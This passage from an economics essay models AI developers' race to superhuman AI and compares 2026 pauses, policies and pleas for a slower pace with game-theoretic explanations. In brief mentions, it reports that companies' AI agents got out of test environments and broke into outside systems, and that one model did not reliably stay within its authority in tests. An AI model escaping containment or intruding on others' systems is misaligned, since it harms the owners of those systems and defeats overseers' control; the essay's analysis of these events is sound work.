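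Even the 65 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. Gan chose how strongly the market rewards an early arrival rather than measuring it. He set the value so that three developers put half of their computing power into research, as his scenario assumes. Interest and shared danger could not explain such a high share, so he attributed the rest to the contest for the prize. If the reward for speed were half as strong, the developers would take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk.

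The 69-month figure depends on two further assumptions. The first is that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so by the end they have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. Only this growth lets them finish using 0.06 percent of their computing power. The second is that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate throughout, which by the end cuts the danger of a given model to about 1/380 of what it would be with no safety knowledge. Either trend could slow long before then. The rule that allows only 12 months' delay depends less on these long-term trends, but it still leaves nearly an even chance of catastrophe.

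Having more developers also shortens the race and raises the risk. With two developers, the race lasts 28 months and the risk is 53 percent, compared with 15 months and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the number of developers doesn't change the total danger at a given pace. If each extra developer adds its own danger, each may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

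### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also asks what happens if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two choose their own pace. The other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule would achieve.

Most of the improvement comes from the developer's own restraint. Even if its rivals had kept racing at the same speed, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent, because the restrained developer accounts for a third of the danger. That share is a further assumption. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that stops when a rival is equally advanced reduces the danger only if that rival responds.

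Rivals may not slow down, although Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to. In Gan's model with three developers, if one holds back slightly, the others slow down when the prize is more than three times what each developer's business would be worth without it, and speed up when it is less. In his baseline, the prize is exactly three times that value. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to a slower common pace would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

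Gan finds that requiring more safety work is a poor substitute for limiting speed. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would raise their capability research to 75 percent, the most the rule allows. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their pace. He therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

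Requiring every developer to publish its findings about capabilities immediately would slow developers without limiting their speed directly. None could get ahead, and each would share fully in the danger its research added to the common frontier, so their incentives would match the common rule. As with cheap imitation in the model by Dai and colleagues, a firm that cannot keep its lead has little reason to hurry. But publication must be complete and immediate, because a delay would restore part of the head start. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

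### When slowing down adds risk

In Gan's model, delay reduces risk only because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Without that growth, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer. If all the danger came from having such models in use, at a constant 1 percent a month, an 18-month takeoff would carry a 16 percent risk and a 69-month takeoff a 50 percent risk. Gan's calibration also includes danger from training. With safety learning removed from that calibration, delay adds risk at every research share, so racing developers would not choose to slow down, nor would a common rule require them to.

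Slow learning can also make the race worse. If safety research were three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the three developers would put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 89 percent. More productive safety research lowers the risk, but developers offset part of the gain by speeding up. If it were a quarter more productive than in the baseline, the risk would fall to 63 percent at the old pace, but only to 66 percent at the faster one.

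Gan counts the danger only until the takeoff ends, so he assumes that if nothing has gone wrong by then, a model that surpasses human scientists is safe afterwards. If the model were still dangerous, the case against delay would be weaker, because finishing sooner would not end the risk. The developers' safety knowledge when they finished would also matter more.

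## Comparing the models with what AI developers did in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their training, and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. Models of preemption, joint delay and mutual stopping predict different responses from rivals when one developer holds back, so the year's events offer a rough check on them.

### What to look for

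If preemption drives the timing, each developer moves earlier than it would without rivals. The frontier developers all entered years ago, so we can now learn little from their order of entry, but the same reasoning applies to each new model. Releases should come at intervals through the year, and a developer that pauses should lose ground because its rivals carry on.

Joint delay would look like a long period in which several developers could profitably start a large training run or release a model, but none did. Once one acted, the others would follow almost immediately. The companies could delay in this way without announcing anything.

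Mutual stopping should leave a visible sequence. One developer stops or slows down, its rivals find out, and they do the same soon afterwards.

These patterns can be hard to tell apart. Two developers that pause in the same month may be responding to each other or to the same bad news. A pause that nobody matches is consistent with preemption, but perhaps the rivals would have matched it if they had noticed in time.

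### Promises to slow down

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure all his rivals would join. Fudenberg and Koh quote his reply, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

These answers fit a prisoner's dilemma and a problem of trust equally well. In the RAND example, both sides prefer joint pacing to a race even when the shared loss is so small that each would race if its rival paced. It would be more informative to know whether either company would keep to a joint pause if it could restart in secret.

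In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense for a firm that expects its rivals to carry on, since it loses less by pausing when they are far behind. A firm that expected its rivals to pause too could do so without a lead.

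In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and proposed a three-step plan. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also promised to admit evaluators. But Outlook India's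 *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Elon Musk's, "Dario is right," endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed.

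On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but asked for legislation that would include speed limits. One proposal was a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and having developers prove their safeguards before going further. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios column, noted that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

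### What the developers held back

The summer and September pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents got out of test environments or broke into outside systems.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling." Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations.

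OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, three days after the press reported the shelving. OpenAI therefore returned to training while holding back a release.

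Anthropic then delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei described the delay in his November essay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said that the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold.

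| Developer | What it held back | When it held back | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Summer, until 28 August for the largest run | Restart under tighter security |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Not public |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | Security overhaul |
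| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Release shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | Depends on progress on security and alignment |

None of these was a complete stop. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time.

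The delay was also small compared with how much development had sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic kept that pace for a year, except for six weeks with no progress at all, it would still make about 1.77 times as much progress as in a full year at its old pace.

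### Whether rivals followed

Release dates show no sign that one developer's pause slowed the others. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold in August, xAI released Grok 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, within days of the start of OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts news commentary. The last came more than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors.

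This is closer to preemption than to joint delay, since there was no long quiet period. Anthropic's experience earlier in the year also fits preemption. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

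Release dates are a poor test of mutual stopping. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after disclosing that it had postponed pretraining a new model, so the delay was not visible in its releases. Google or OpenAI could also have slowed their training without yet affecting their releases.

Suppose a rival takes four months to get from the start of pretraining to a release. If it had responded to OpenAI's announcement of 18 August by postponing a new run, it would not have missed a release until mid-December. The effects of Anthropic's delay would appear later. A longer Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites Yahoo Finance's estimate that extending the delay beyond January might affect the business in the second half of 2027.

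The pauses were also too short, and news of them too slow, for rivals to respond well in the way the models describe. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than two weeks, but the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. For three weeks, a rival that wanted to match OpenAI's pace might have thought that training was still on hold. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, so its rival does not face this uncertainty.

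The closest thing to one AI developer following another was Anthropic's summer pause, which it disclosed 13 days after OpenAI disclosed its own. But both companies had just had security failures, so each had its own reason to pause. Similarly, property developers in Vancouver may have started building at the same time because prices had risen for all of them.

OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, such inspection can make restraint easier by shortening the time a developer can work in secret, but the promises were not yet an agreement to slow down.

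### Three explanations for a pause

A developer may have good reasons to pause even if it ignores its rivals. If its agents break into other companies' systems, it may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract regulators. If someone steals its model weights, competitors may get for free what it spent heavily to develop. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation best, since they began after its own security failures and ended after it had tightened its defences. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it may have accepted these to avoid larger losses from further security failures.

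Calling for a slower pace may also benefit a developer commercially. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that large developers could afford the rules and start-ups could not. According to the Chinese UA.News article, Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how developers could earn a profit, because each new generation of models costs more.

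Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the rise is weak evidence of how costly the market thought the delay would be. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay, and index funds were buying its shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes.

The option value of waiting could explain Anthropic's November delay even without an incident or commercial motive. Spending on a large training run is irreversible, and Anthropic might learn by waiting whether its safeguards are good enough. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January, which resembles waiting for a trigger more than following a fixed calendar. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, so the delay looks more like paying for a pilot before making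 a larger commitment than simply waiting for news.

Such a delay hurts a developer more when it has rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead, but less than a sixth of a nine-month lead. Under Anthropic's February policy, a small lead would be a reason not to pause. Anthropic delayed anyway, so the February rewrite, which removed a promise to pause, was a poor predictor of what the company would do.

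The remaining explanation is strategic restraint, in which a developer slows down because it expects its rivals to notice and do the same. Amodei argues that responsible practices spread between companies. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He also said he was describing Anthropic's recent steps in the hope that others would find them useful.

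But restraint can spread only if rivals see it and believe it. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or could check when the work restarted. Anthropic first disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risk factors in its share prospectus, and Amodei's essay publicised it five weeks later. A company that mainly wanted its rivals to follow would probably have announced the delay sooner and let an outsider confirm it. However, Anthropic may have had several motives, and a prospectus limits what a company can safely say about its plans.

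Competition law makes the companies' own explanations harder to trust. Rivals that agree to slow down together could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Developers that were coordinating would therefore have a reason to describe their pauses as independent decisions.

### What would tell the explanations apart

| | Own costs | Option value of waiting | Strategic restraint |
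|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses when | Continuing would expose it to losses | It expects to learn something useful soon | It expects rivals to respond |
| It restarts when | It has fixed the problem | It has learned enough, or waiting costs too much | Rivals keep racing, or safety catches up |
| It needs rivals to know | No | No | Yes |
| A larger lead makes the pause | Easier to afford | Longer | Less dependent on rivals' response |

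Outsiders cannot use the 2026 cases to distinguish between these explanations because they do not know what each developer planned to do before it paused, how large it thought its lead was, or what it expected its rivals to do. The cases are also not independent, since OpenAI accounts for most of them and the same security worries affected the whole industry.

A few observations would be weak evidence even if outsiders could see every response. Suppose a developer practising mutual restraint would visibly slow down after half of its rivals' pauses, while one that ignored its rivals would appear to slow down after a quarter of them, because delays are common anyway. The chance of seeing exactly one apparent slowdown after three pauses would be 38 percent for the first developer and 42 percent for the second. Seeing none would favour the view that the developer ignored its rivals, but only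 by about 3.4 to 1.

The most useful new evidence would be a record of each developer's planned training dates, given to an outsider before any pause. Economists could then measure how long each developer delayed. Embedded evaluators could keep this record and also track the share of computing power that each developer uses to make its models more capable. If that share fell shortly after a rival paused, that would be much better evidence of a response than the absence of a release months later.

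It would also help to compare pauses that rivals could see with similar ones they could not. Rivals should slow down mainly after the visible pauses if developers practise mutual restraint, whereas visibility should make little difference if developers pause for their own protection. Evaluators will probably start work at different companies on different dates, which might allow this comparison unless the dates simply follow each company's latest security failure.

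Anthropic's decision in January will be a small test of these explanations. If it restarts as soon as its security work is finished, whatever Google and OpenAI are doing, that would point to its own costs or the value of waiting as the reason for the pause. If it restarts with the work unfinished and says that its rivals did not slow down, that would point to strategic restraint, although a developer that had found waiting too expensive might do the same.
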